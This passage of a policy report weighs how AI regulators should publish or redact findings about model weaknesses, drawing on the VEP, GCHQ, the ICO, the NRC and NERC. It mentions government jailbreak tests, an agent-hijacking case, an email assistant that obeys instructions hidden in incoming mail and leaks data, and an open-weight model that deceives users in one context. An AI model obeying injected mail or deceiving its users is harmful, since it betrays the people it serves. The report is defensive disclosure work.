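The exceptions are broad. A non-disclosure agreement with a company or foreign government can prevent disclosure, and a classified annex covers others. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details, so it knew too little about the flaw to submit it for review.

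### What the public can count

Congress has never put the process into law, but it requires annual reports on it. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that ODNI must give the intelligence committees a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed. A public appendix must state how many flaws they disclosed and how many of those flaws vendors then patched.

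ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of those flaws for the first time, and the other ten were reconsidered from earlier years, so the yearly review does sometimes change the outcome. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws withheld, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws the board considered or a small fraction. ODNI also reported that the number patched was unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The law calls for appendices going back to 2018, but Zero Day found only this one, and no figures for a later year appear to be public.

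A percentage can mislead too. In 2015 the NSA said it had released more than 91% of the flaws that its internal review had considered in products made and used in the United States. EFF doubted the figure, which leaves out foreign products and any flaws that skipped the review. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked its secrets, objected that counts mean little without severity, according to The Washington Times. An agency that disclosed 39 minor flaws and kept one that opened every bank's network could truthfully report a disclosure rate of 97.5%.

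### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends networks. GCHQ discloses flaws by default and reviews its decisions to keep them secret at least once a year. It exempts flaws that an ally has already put through a similar process and flaws in products the vendor no longer supports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, oversees how GCHQ applies the process, and the American charter has no equivalent oversight.

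China regulates companies and researchers instead. Under rules in force since 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. They can ask for an exception, but two ministries must assess the case first. Researchers also may not publish tools made to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

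Parts of this resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the state learns about flaws while they can still be exploited. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the industry ministry shares reports from its database with bodies that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. A Western regulator that passed jailbreak reports to an intelligence agency would invite the same suspicion, and companies would have reason to tell it as little as possible.

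### Criticisms of the process, and the replies

Critics of the American process complain most about how much it leaves out. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, discusses flaws that the NSA kept secret in network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. The White House's criteria favoured disclosing flaws in widely used products, which certainly included Cisco's, but because of the loopholes the NSA probably did not directly violate the president's policy.

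Thompson (2021) complains in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* that the government had not delivered the transparency it promised. Accountability inside the process is also weak. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or a successor, in charge, but the White House abolished that post six months later. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson wants Congress to write the process into law, with coordinated disclosure as the default.

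Rob Joyce, the coordinator who published the charter, replied that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The stockpile may also be smaller than people imagine. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia, used interviews, public documents and budget figures to estimate that the NSA held dozens of flaws, not thousands (Fortune (2016) covered his talk). In January 2020, the agency told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw that it could have kept secret. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* acknowledged the praise for this disclosure but still raised doubts about the process as a whole. Outsiders can't settle the argument because they can't see the flaws the government keeps secret.

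AI has revived calls for reform. In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will discover so many. *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, also calls for an update. A board that meets monthly can debate a few dozen flaws a year, but it can't give thousands the same attention. The case for keeping a flaw secret also weakens if rival governments can find it by running a similar model, whatever rediscovery rates were in the past. The government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, raises the related question of who decides when the vendor is told, which Schlangen (2026) asks in the title of *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*.

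### A warning without the mechanism: December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. The NSA didn't identify the weakness or the systems affected.

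The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. He said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

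There was a good argument for warning early. The NSA pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, so every month of delay exposes more data. Organisations can also replace their encryption without knowing how anyone would break it, so publishing the mechanism would mostly have helped attackers and researchers.

But the remedy gave clues about the mechanism. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, while allowing larger versions of some established ones as a stopgap. The guidance doesn't say that any of these methods is broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the flagged methods and inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack a common family of elliptic curves without a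 quantum computer.

Others filled the gap with their own statements. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both of the main algorithms used in web encryption were affected. Joyce, now out of government, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

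Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries that the panic will cause a rushed upgrade that takes down important systems. The agencies could have reduced this risk without describing the attack by issuing a joint notice on which organisations needed to act ahead of schedule, whether ordinary customers should do anything, and when the next update would come. The NCSC did some of this on 3 December, when Whitehouse said that the public should not worry about their bank accounts and that the 2030 deadline for the most important systems had not changed. Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide, because a rival with a capable model might need only that hint to find the attack.

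An AI regulator could issue the same kind of warning in Case B, the leaking email assistant, because customers need only the product's name to act on it. In Case C, the deceptive open-weight model, the warning would be less useful to businesses that have to keep their copies running.

### How a regulator's choice differs

Soghoian thinks the VEP probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It may not cover jailbreaks either. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It excludes some cases of merely misusing a device's existing features. A persuasive prompt could arguably be either an exploit or a misuse of a feature.

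The purpose is different too. An intelligence agency may lose a source of intelligence when it tells a vendor about a flaw, whereas a regulator loses nothing by telling the developer and will normally do so. The harder question for a regulator is how much to tell everyone else. Most of its disclosure decisions will involve options between full disclosure and silence, which are secondary in the VEP.

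Regulators can't adopt the VEP unchanged, because they also have to justify their decisions. Officials in the VEP can keep their reasons secret because they aren't accusing anyone. A company facing a fine is entitled to know the evidence, and the public needs enough of it to judge whether the penalty was fair.

### Could an intelligence agency delay a public record?

A regulator has no use for a jailbreak, but its government's intelligence agencies might. They gain little from the prompts in Case A if they can buy access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but they could gain much more from Cases B and C. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant send out private data would let them read the mail of any foreign ministry that uses the assistant. A context that makes an open-weight model deceive its users would be useful against any foreign company that runs a copy of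 the model.

Regulators have legitimate reasons to consult these agencies, which may know that criminals already use a method and which have testers a small regulator can't afford. The White House asked the NSA for this kind of help with Fable 5. Under the standing process that CNAS proposed, the NSA and CAISI would authorise public disclosure in a way "that minimizes security risk". Taken alone, that test would favour publishing nothing, since it leaves out what customers and other developers would gain from disclosure.

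Publication could be delayed in several ways. If the NSA writes the test report, it can classify the report, and the regulator can't lift the classification. If an ally supplies the finding in secret, the regulator may need the ally's permission to release it, which was roughly the NCSC's position in December. An agency might also informally ask the regulator to wait, and outsiders would never learn of it. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, forbids classifying information to conceal violations of the law, prevent embarrassment to an organisation or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. Those limits help only if someone outside the agency can check whether a classification complies with them.

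A formal VEP review could also take about eight weeks, longer than the 45 days suggested for publishing a first account of each case. The steps before the board take 13 business days, the next monthly meeting could be four weeks away, and telling the vendor could take another seven business days. An appeal would add more time.

The definition of "publicly known" offers a way round this, because a flaw no longer meets the charter's conditions for review once the vendor knows about it. In Case A the developer already knows. In Cases B and C, the regulator's warning to the companies on day 0 would put the flaw outside the VEP, and the regulator can consult the intelligence agencies afterwards. Before it asks the agencies for help, the regulator should also write its own unclassified record of the tests, so that the facts don't exist only in a document that someone else controls.

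### A procedure for regulators

The proposal below adapts the VEP to enforcement. No regulator has tried it.

| Question | VEP | Proposal for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Ten departments and agencies, some of which may want to use the flaw | A five-member panel, chaired by a senior official from outside the case team |
| What do intelligence agencies do? | Vote | Give evidence without voting |
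| What is the starting point? | Tell the vendor | Publish each item, except text that would work as an attack |
| Who sees the reasons? | Officials with clearance | The public sees a summary; a court or other reviewer sees them in full |
| When does secrecy end? | No final date, but a review each year | Within six months, unless the panel renews it after new tests |
| What happens then? | The government may tell the vendor | The regulator restores the missing passage to the public record |
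| What does the public count? | Flaws disclosed | Items published, withheld and later released, by severity |

Besides the chair, the panel would include a technical tester, a lawyer, an official who represents the product's customers and an outside expert bound by confidentiality. The tester can explain how an attacker could use a passage, and the customers' representative can explain what customers would lose if it were withheld. Staff who built the case would present it but not vote. The accused company could argue for withholding a passage or for publishing one that helps its defence.

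The panel's lawyer would first remove anything the law forbids the regulator to publish. The default would be to publish everything else. A member who wants to withhold an item would have to identify the harm, explain how publication would cause it, and show that neither delaying publication nor rewording the item would prevent it.

The panel would instead withhold working prompts by default, because people will copy a published prompt within minutes and publication can't be undone. A prompt wrongly withheld can still be published the next month. Anyone who wants a prompt published would have to show what it would teach readers that a description couldn't.

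For each item it withholds, the panel would record the harm, the legal ground, the evidence, the vote, the date of the next decision and any request for delay from another agency. The public summary could be a single line, such as "Twelve prompts withheld on public security grounds until 1 June."

The regulator would release the passage before that date if testers showed that the repair withstood reworded attacks on every affected model, or if the method was circulating so widely that withholding it protected nobody. To renew secrecy on that date, the panel would have to repeat the tests, and a majority would then have to vote for it again. After two years, only an outside reviewer could extend it. The judge who oversees GCHQ's process in Britain is a model for that role. Snowden also proposed a time limit on keeping flaws secret, according to The Washington Times.

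When a withheld passage no longer needs to be secret, the regulator should add it to the original document, mark what changed and tell the people who received the first version. The PCAOB releases its withheld criticisms when a firm fails to fix the problem, but an AI regulator would usually release a passage because the problem had been fixed. In the EU, the AI Act requires officials to delete data they no longer need, which could leave nothing to release. The Commission would therefore have to keep the withheld passages as part of its decision and delete the other prompts its evaluators collected.

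The yearly count should include the number of requests for delay, the age of the oldest item still withheld, and the number of weaknesses developers had repaired. ODNI's appendix lacks the last figure, which a regulator can collect more easily because its testers have to check repairs anyway.

### Objections to the proposal

A small regulator may not have enough staff for this. Testers at the European Commission's AI Office, for example, would have to take time away from testing models to write reasons. The panel should therefore meet only to consider items that someone wants to withhold or that contain working attack text. Routine facts such as the product's name and the date of the failure could go straight into the record. In an emergency, the chair could issue a warning without consulting the panel first and explain it to the panel within a week.

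Intelligence officials could object that outsiders might expose an operation or a danger they don't understand. A panel without access to classified evidence may make that mistake. One answer is to give security clearances to the chair and the outside expert. Another is to let an agency appeal to a minister, who would have perhaps 14 days to order a delay in writing. The regulator would then count the order in its yearly figures, even if it couldn't give the reason.

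The panel's reasons could also leak information. If it wrote that 12 prompts "still work on a competitor's model", attackers would know to try them elsewhere. The public summary should therefore give only the legal ground, though even that reveals something. In the United States, a claim under Exemption 7(F) indicates that somebody's physical safety is at stake, so a reader could guess that the jailbreak helps with more than fraud. Yearly counts carry a similar risk if a regulator decides only two cases a year. It could combine several years, but the figures would be less useful.

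A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows whether the VEP works well. Its secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing its decisions with what happened afterwards, so its long use is only weak evidence that regulators should copy it. Regulators could start with a two-year trial. When they release information they had withheld, they could include enough detail for others to judge whether withholding it was necessary.

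## Writing the public record and redacting it

A fact that looked harmless when a panel approved it for release can become dangerous once it is written into the public document. Agencies that deal with data breaches, nuclear plants and power grids have faced this problem for years and have reached very different answers.

### Two British penalty notices

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, publishes long notices that retell an attack step by step. In October 2020 it fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 attack that may have exposed data on about 430,000 people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) traces the attack from a remote login, through the airline's network, to a lookalike website that collected customers' card details.

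The ICO published the failures that other companies could learn from. The attacker got in with only a contractor's username and password because the account had no multi-factor authentication. A file on the network contained an administrator's password in plain text. A test feature left running since December 2015 had stored card details unnecessarily.

Elsewhere, the ICO wrote that BA's experts thought the attacker "was able to break out of the Citrix environment", but the explanation of how is blank. Two whole paragraphs and the titles of two later steps are also blank. *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes heavy redaction in the part on BA's system administrator account.

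Some of the unredacted text gives clues. The ICO named the Windows feature BA had since used to restrict access, and redacted only what BA had restricted. A specialist can work backwards from a remedy to a weakness, as Valsorda did with the cryptography warnings. A footnote mentions an objection, apparently BA's, that the ICO did not need to give so much technical detail about each step. The objection has some force, because a redacted notice is harder to follow than a shorter one written without the sensitive parts.

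The ICO made a different choice about what to publish in October 2025, when it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after attackers stole data on more than six million people. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the regulator had first proposed £45 million, and Capita admitted liability. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) names the malicious file, the attackers' tools and the administrator account they took over, and gives times to the minute. An alarm went off eight minutes after the attackers got in, but Capita took about 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. Its own security tests had found the underlying weakness at least three times in the previous eight months.

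This time the ICO redacted the name of a supplier, the number of security analysts and details of Capita's new defences, but it described the old attack openly. That approach works for a company network, where the infected computer and the stolen password no longer matter. It is less suitable for jailbreaks, because a method that worked on one model in March may still work on its successor in October.

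Most readers did not need to read either notice, because the ICO also issued a short press statement advising other organisations to respond promptly to alerts and share security test results across the whole business.

### Describing a flaw by its effect

The FTC usually keeps its complaints more general. In 2016 it accused the router maker ASUS of leaving customers' files exposed. It alleged that an attacker could skip the login screen and reach a customer's storage drive by opening a particular web address, but it did not publish the address. It also alleged that hackers had got into more than 12,900 customers' drives, and that ASUS had been slow to fix its flaws and warn people. Researchers had already publicised the weakness, so leaving out the address did little to stop attackers, but it did not harm the FTC's case either.

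In December 2025 the agency brought a complaint against Illuminate Education, a school software company. It alleged that a hacker had reached data on more than 10 million students with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. Any competitor who reads that knows immediately to check whether its own former employees' logins still work. There was hardly any attack method to redact, because the company had missed a routine security task.

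A description of this kind is usually enough for a deception charge, which depends on the difference between what a company promised and what its product did. If the company contests the charge, it can demand details, and the regulator can supply them under seal.

AI regulators can adapt a test from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when deciding how much detail to publish. US listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but they may leave out technical information so detailed that it would "impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident". An official can ask whether each sentence of a draft would impede a repair, and ask again after the repair, when the answer may have changed. But the SEC's test protects only the company's own repair. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still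 work on a competitor's model, so an AI regulator has to apply the test to every affected product.

### A public letter with a withheld enclosure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects security at nuclear plants, took security information off its website after the attacks of September 2001. In 2004 its commissioners told staff to "make no information publicly available" from security assessments. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) records that the commissioners later softened this instruction. The NRC now discloses that an inspection took place and that inspectors found something, but not what they found.

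For example, ExchangeMonitor's *Minor Security Violations at Oyster Creek Spent Fuel Storage Site* (2021) could report that in August 2021 inspectors recorded three violations of "very low security significance" at a spent fuel store at Oyster Creek, a closed nuclear plant in New Jersey. Neighbours could see from these details that the problem was minor, without the report showing an intruder how to get in.

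The NRC normally grades findings at nuclear power plants green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. For security findings, it tells the public only whether the grade is green or worse. This gives a local politician enough to start asking questions without showing attackers which plant has the most serious weakness.

The agency is more forthcoming with totals. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 162 inspections in 2025 and 64 findings, two of which led to escalated enforcement. Inspectors also staged 33 mock attacks and rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

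The totals are hard to interpret without the details. Findings fell by 48% from 2024, but the NRC carried out fewer inspections because of a gap in government funding, and it also changed how it inspects, so an outsider cannot tell how much the plants improved. An auditor with access to the withheld files can partly make up for the missing details. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) called the programme "fundamentally robust" but inefficient in places.

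The most useful thing to copy is the layout the NRC (2026) used when it sent its results to Congress, with the public results in one enclosure and the sensitive ones in another. Because the NRC left plants' weaknesses out of the public part, it did not have to redact them. According to a note on the covering letter, the letter needs no protection once separated from the restricted enclosure. The NRC also explains in the letter that when inspectors find a problem, the plant must put equivalent protection in place, such as extra guards, until it corrects the problem.

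### The electricity regulators' reversal

Power grid regulators moved in the opposite direction from the NRC. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces cybersecurity standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. When NERC penalises a company, it files a notice with FERC. From July 2010, NERC published a version of each notice that described the violation and usually the repair, but called the company an "unidentified registered entity".

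By 2019 NERC had made one exception. It named the Southwestern Power Administration, which argued that FERC had no authority to fine a federal agency, because readers could not have understood the dispute without the name.

In 2018 FERC received its first freedom-of-information request for a violator's name, and many more followed. Its staff considered case by case whether the name, added to the details already public, would help someone plan an attack, and they released a few names where they thought it would not. Withholding a name also did not guarantee anonymity. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations, and journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy.

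FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (August 2019) proposed reversing the arrangement. NERC would publish the violator's name, the standard it had broken and the penalty. It would withhold the exact requirement within the standard, the nature of the violation and the repair, and would file the notice only after the company had finished the repair.

The staffs argued that a name and a detailed description are most dangerous together. If regulators publish the description, people may still learn the name from an employee or "through deduction based on seemingly insignificant details". The staffs also expected fewer mistakes, because NERC would no longer have to redact each notice line by line. They conceded that named companies might attract more scanning and phishing, but thought the three facts alone would not help anyone plan a focused attack.

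The industry disagreed. The IRC (2019), a council of regional grid operators, accepted that naming violators could attract hackers and asked for changes to the plan. The Joint Trade Associations (2019), which represented utilities, pointed out that companies could read redacted notices of other companies' violations, access they would lose under the proposal. Utility Dive reported that the associations also argued that transparency "can benefit malicious actors".

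In 2020 the staffs sided with the objectors and decided to treat each filing as entirely confidential. NERC stopped posting even the redacted versions, which for ten years had let the public read about violations without the names. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called this "a complete 180" in Utility Dive's *NERC, FERC recommend public anonymity for utilities violating power system security rules*.

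There is a reasonable case for secrecy about grid violations, because utilities run equipment that takes years to replace, a successful attack could cut off power to a city, and a company that neglected one rule may have neglected others. But most household customers can't choose who runs the wires, so publicity is one of the few ways they can put pressure on a utility. Without names or details, outsiders also can't judge whether NERC's penalties are too low or whether the same companies keep offending. Hackers presumably scan large utilities anyway, and the 2019 paper gave no figures for how much more they would scan a utility that had been named.

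The argument for hiding names is much weaker for AI developers. Only a few companies build the leading models, and people try to jailbreak all of them from the day of release, so naming one doesn't alert attackers to a target they had overlooked. Publishing the details is more dangerous, so the 2019 proposal's division between names and details is sensible for a large developer. A small software firm like the one in Case B is closer to a utility, because attackers may first learn of its product from the notice. Its customers still need the name, usually before the repair is complete.

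### How government testers report results

Government AI testers often publish how much effort their attacks took and how often they succeeded, but leave out the methods. In a December 2025 report on trends, the UK AI Security Institute said its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

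CAISI reported success rates in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under what it called a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A business can use these figures to choose between the models, while an attacker learns from them only that DeepSeek's model is easy to jailbreak.

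Sometimes the companies publish the testers' findings. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two disclosures from 2025. OpenAI reported that government researchers had found two flaws in its agent. Its engineers first thought the flaws were harmless, but the researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent half the time. Anthropic reported that government testing had exposed a universal jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic's account shows how serious the problem was but contains almost nothing an attacker could use.

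The effort testers spend looking for a vulnerability is easy to misread. The UK testers who worked with OpenAI had prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without any guardrails, and internal safety documents. An outsider with none of that might need far longer. A long search that finds nothing can also make a model look safer than it is. CNAS quotes an Anthropic result from January 2026, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, but stronger attack methods appeared the following month. A regulator that publishes hours or attempts should add the date, the testers' level of access and what they counted as a success.

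The testers sometimes publish their methods. In February 2026 the UK institute published a paper on an automated way of finding jailbreaks in closed models. Other researchers can use such a paper to build defences. A regulator should still avoid writing in a decision that a particular published method works on a particular product, because that saves attackers from having to try the others.

### What to do with each field

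A record of an AI weakness needs about a dozen fields. The table gives a default for each, but the panel can depart from it, and the law may require something different.

| Field | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish | Customers need the name, and most of the deterrence depends on it |
| Model version | Publish | People running their own copies cannot act without it |
| Dates | Publish the month; delay exact days until the repair holds | Months show how slow the developer was, but an exact day can lead readers to the update that fixed the flaw |
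| Kind of flaw | Publish | "Jailbreak" or "security flaw" is too general to help an attacker |
| Consequence | Publish | Readers need to know what the model did in order to judge the case |
| Severity | Publish a broad band; delay the separate scores | The scores reveal how easy the attack is and how widely it works |
| Duty breached | Publish | The penalty depends on it |
| Failed process | Publish management failures; delay gaps in testing | A gap in testing tells attackers where to look |
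| Fix status | Publish whether users are protected; withhold partial results | Customers need a plain answer, but "blocks four variants out of five" invites people to search for the fifth |
| Method | Delay, then describe in general terms | It can help other developers, but only after repairs have withstood reworded attacks |
| Prompts | Withhold | Anyone can copy them |
| Harmful outputs | Withhold | They stay dangerous after the repair |

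The last row deserves more caution than it usually gets. A good repair makes a jailbreak prompt useless on the repaired model, but it doesn't affect working attack code the model has already written. Outputs may therefore have to stay secret for longer than the prompts that produced them. The regulator can instead publish an expert's opinion of an output, such as "a competent criminal could have used this without changes".

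If the regulator writes that a weakness is "not yet fixed", it encourages attackers, but if it leaves out the fix status, customers may assume they are safe. The NRC avoids this problem by requiring temporary protection and then saying so. An AI regulator could do the same if the developer agrees to switch off the affected feature until the weakness is fixed. If there is no temporary protection, the regulator should tell customers the status when they can do something about it, as in Case B. In Case A they mostly can't, so the regulator can leave the status out until its publication deadline. It should never write that a developer "has taken steps" when it knows the steps didn't work.

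Every record should also state what access the testers had, for the reasons above. It should include the panel's public summary of what it has withheld, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

### How redaction fails

The most basic redaction mistake is to cover words instead of deleting them. In 2007, FTC staff blacked out Whole Foods' secrets in papers filed in the agency's case against a supermarket merger involving the company, but the text was still in the file and a reporter could copy it. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with the same mistake, and journalists read the blacked-out passages by pasting them into another document.

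To prevent this, staff should delete the words, put a standard marker such as "[withheld: public security]" in their place, and create a new file. A different person should then copy all the text out of that file, search it for phrases that should have been deleted, and check for comments, attachments and earlier versions. The marker should always be the same length, because readers can use the width of a black box that exactly fits a missing name or number to test their guesses.

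Confidential material can be published by accident along with an exhibit. In September 2023, during the FTC's challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, a court website carried exhibits from Microsoft with confidential plans for future Xbox consoles still attached. An AI regulator can lower this risk by filing a hash of each prompt instead of the text and letting the judge see the text separately. It should also download the exhibits from the court's website as soon as they appear, to check the same files the public gets.

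Details that are safe to publish separately can also be harmful in combination. The ICO redacted the number of Capita's security analysts before and after the attack but disclosed that the number had doubled, so anyone who learns one figure can work out the other. In an AI case, the details might be a date in the decision, the developer's release notes for that week, and a remark by an expert in court. Using a language model, someone can search all of them in minutes for possible connections.

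Before publishing a decision, a regulator can test whether the draft would help someone rebuild the jailbreak. It gives one group of testers everything already public, and a second group the same material plus the draft. Both groups get a current AI model and two days to rebuild the jailbreak. If only the second group succeeds, the draft probably helped and needs redacting. If both succeed, the danger came mostly from sources other than the draft. With only a few testers in each group, luck could easily decide the result, so a failure to rebuild the jailbreak is weaker evidence than a success.

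Removing a few words from a prompt is a particularly poor form of redaction because the remaining text shows the prompt's structure, and a reader can ask a model to fill the gaps and then try each version. Officials should withhold the whole prompt or none of it.

Regulators can also hide too much. The passages Kentucky had blacked out included TikTok's own figures for a tool meant to limit teenagers' screen time, which showed that average use had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Confidentiality agreements covered the figures, but publishing them would have endangered nobody, and they were among the facts parents would most have wanted to know.

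Agencies also use secrecy to protect themselves. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and three widows sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, even to the judge, and won in the Supreme Court in 1953. Almost 50 years later, one victim's daughter found the declassified report. It described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because the government might have feared revealing other things about the aircraft. Even so, the government could have given the families at least part of the explanation decades earlier.

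An AI regulator could face the same temptation if, for example, a researcher had reported the jailbreak to it a year earlier and nobody had replied. To guard against this, staff should give a specific reason for every redaction, and a reviewer from outside the case team should ask how an attacker could use the redacted words. If the reviewer can't think of a way and no law requires secrecy, the regulator should publish the words.

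### Case A at four levels of detail

The drafts below are for Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model whose developer had advertised it as resistant to misuse. The company, dates and results are invented. Each draft is meant for a different time or reader.

The shortest is for the day the regulator opens proceedings, when the jailbreak may still work:

> On 3 March the regulator opened proceedings against Company A over statements about the safety of Model A. It will publish more information by 17 April.

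Investors and journalists learn that there is a case. Customers learn very little, which is acceptable here because they could do nothing about the jailbreak. By giving a date, the regulator commits to saying more.

The next level suits a complaint or a press release:

> Company A advertised Model A as resistant to use in cyberattacks. The regulator's testers got past the model's safeguards and obtained help with several kinds of cyberattack. Company A's own staff had reported the weakness in November, but the company kept making the claim until March. The regulator considers the weakness serious.

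This draft contains the promise, the failure and the delay, the facts needed to support a deception charge. It omits the regulator's warning to other developers, because mentioning it would hint that the jailbreak works on their models too.

The full decision comes after the repair:

> In November, Company A's staff told two senior managers about a universal jailbreak in Model A. The managers did not order a repair and left the company's safety claim on its website. In February, the regulator's testers used an ordinary customer account to try 40 cyberattack tasks on version 4.1 of Model A, ten times each. They obtained prohibited help in 312 of 400 attempts. Model A completed 31 of the tasks, while the best of three weaker public models, without a jailbreak, completed five. Company A repaired the safeguards after the regulator wrote to it in March. The testers then made 1,200 attempts, 900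 of them with reworded prompts, and obtained no prohibited help. The regulator has withheld twelve prompts and the model's answers on public security grounds. It will review that decision by 1 December.

Each number here addresses something a sceptical reader might doubt. The use of an ordinary account shows that an outsider could have done the same. The comparison with weaker models shows that the jailbreak gave attackers something new. The 900 reworded attempts show that the company did more than block one wording, though an attacker may still find one the testers missed. The decision identifies the roles at fault for ignoring a report. It leaves out which tasks succeeded, because that would show where the safeguards were weakest.

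The last level is an annex that only vetted readers may see:

> This is copy 7 of 12, for the named reader only. It records the exact build of Model A, its settings, and the time of each of the 1,600 attempts. It includes the results for each task, including those on which the safeguards held, along with the testers' explanation of why the jailbreak worked and a list of the rewordings they tried. It contains a hash of each of the twelve prompts, but readers may see the prompts themselves only on the regulator's computers. It also contains an expert's grade for each of the model's answers, but the regulator shows the answers themselves only to the court and to a government testing body.

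The readers would include the safeguards teams of affected developers, the company's outside advisers, and a few independent researchers. The regulator should log who opens each copy, and could vary the wording slightly between copies to trace any leak.

One objection to the published decision is that the public has to take the test results on trust. The annex can address this if the confidentiality agreement lets the researchers say publicly whether they got the same results. They could then contradict the regulator without revealing a prompt.

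### Levels for Cases B and C

In Case B, where an email assistant leaks mailbox data, the regulator should publish a second-level warning by day 7 instead of a bare notice, with an instruction to switch the assistant off. Once the firm has stopped the leak and customers have had time to update, the regulator can publish more than it would in Case A. It can explain that the assistant followed instructions in incoming mail, name the permission at fault, and describe the repair. The regulator needs a restricted annex only if similar assistants from other firms still leak.

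Case C, the open-weight model that deceives its users in a certain context, also starts at the second level, with the alert due on day 30. The regulator can then send an annex with a test to the largest known users, but it can't vet or contact users whom the developer can't identify. The regulator should therefore name the triggering context in its full decision if a corrected version is available and the known users have had about two weeks to switch. It can still withhold the exact inputs its evaluators used, because a business can write its own test from a description of the context.

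## Giving the flaw an identifier: CVE records and AI databases

Even when a decision describes a flaw clearly, readers may not know whether it is one they have already read about. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program addresses this problem for software by giving each publicly known flaw a unique number and a short public entry, called a CVE record. CISA funds the program, and the non-profit organisation MITRE runs it. A regulator that cites a flaw's CVE number helps customers find the vendor's advisory, the fix and any later correction. But the program's rules were designed for software, and many AI findings fit them badly.

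### How a flaw gets a number

By the end of March 2026, 502 organisations could assign CVE numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). These numbering authorities include vendors, researchers, bug bounty companies and national cybersecurity teams. Each may number only flaws within an agreed scope, such as its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, the first chance to number a flaw.

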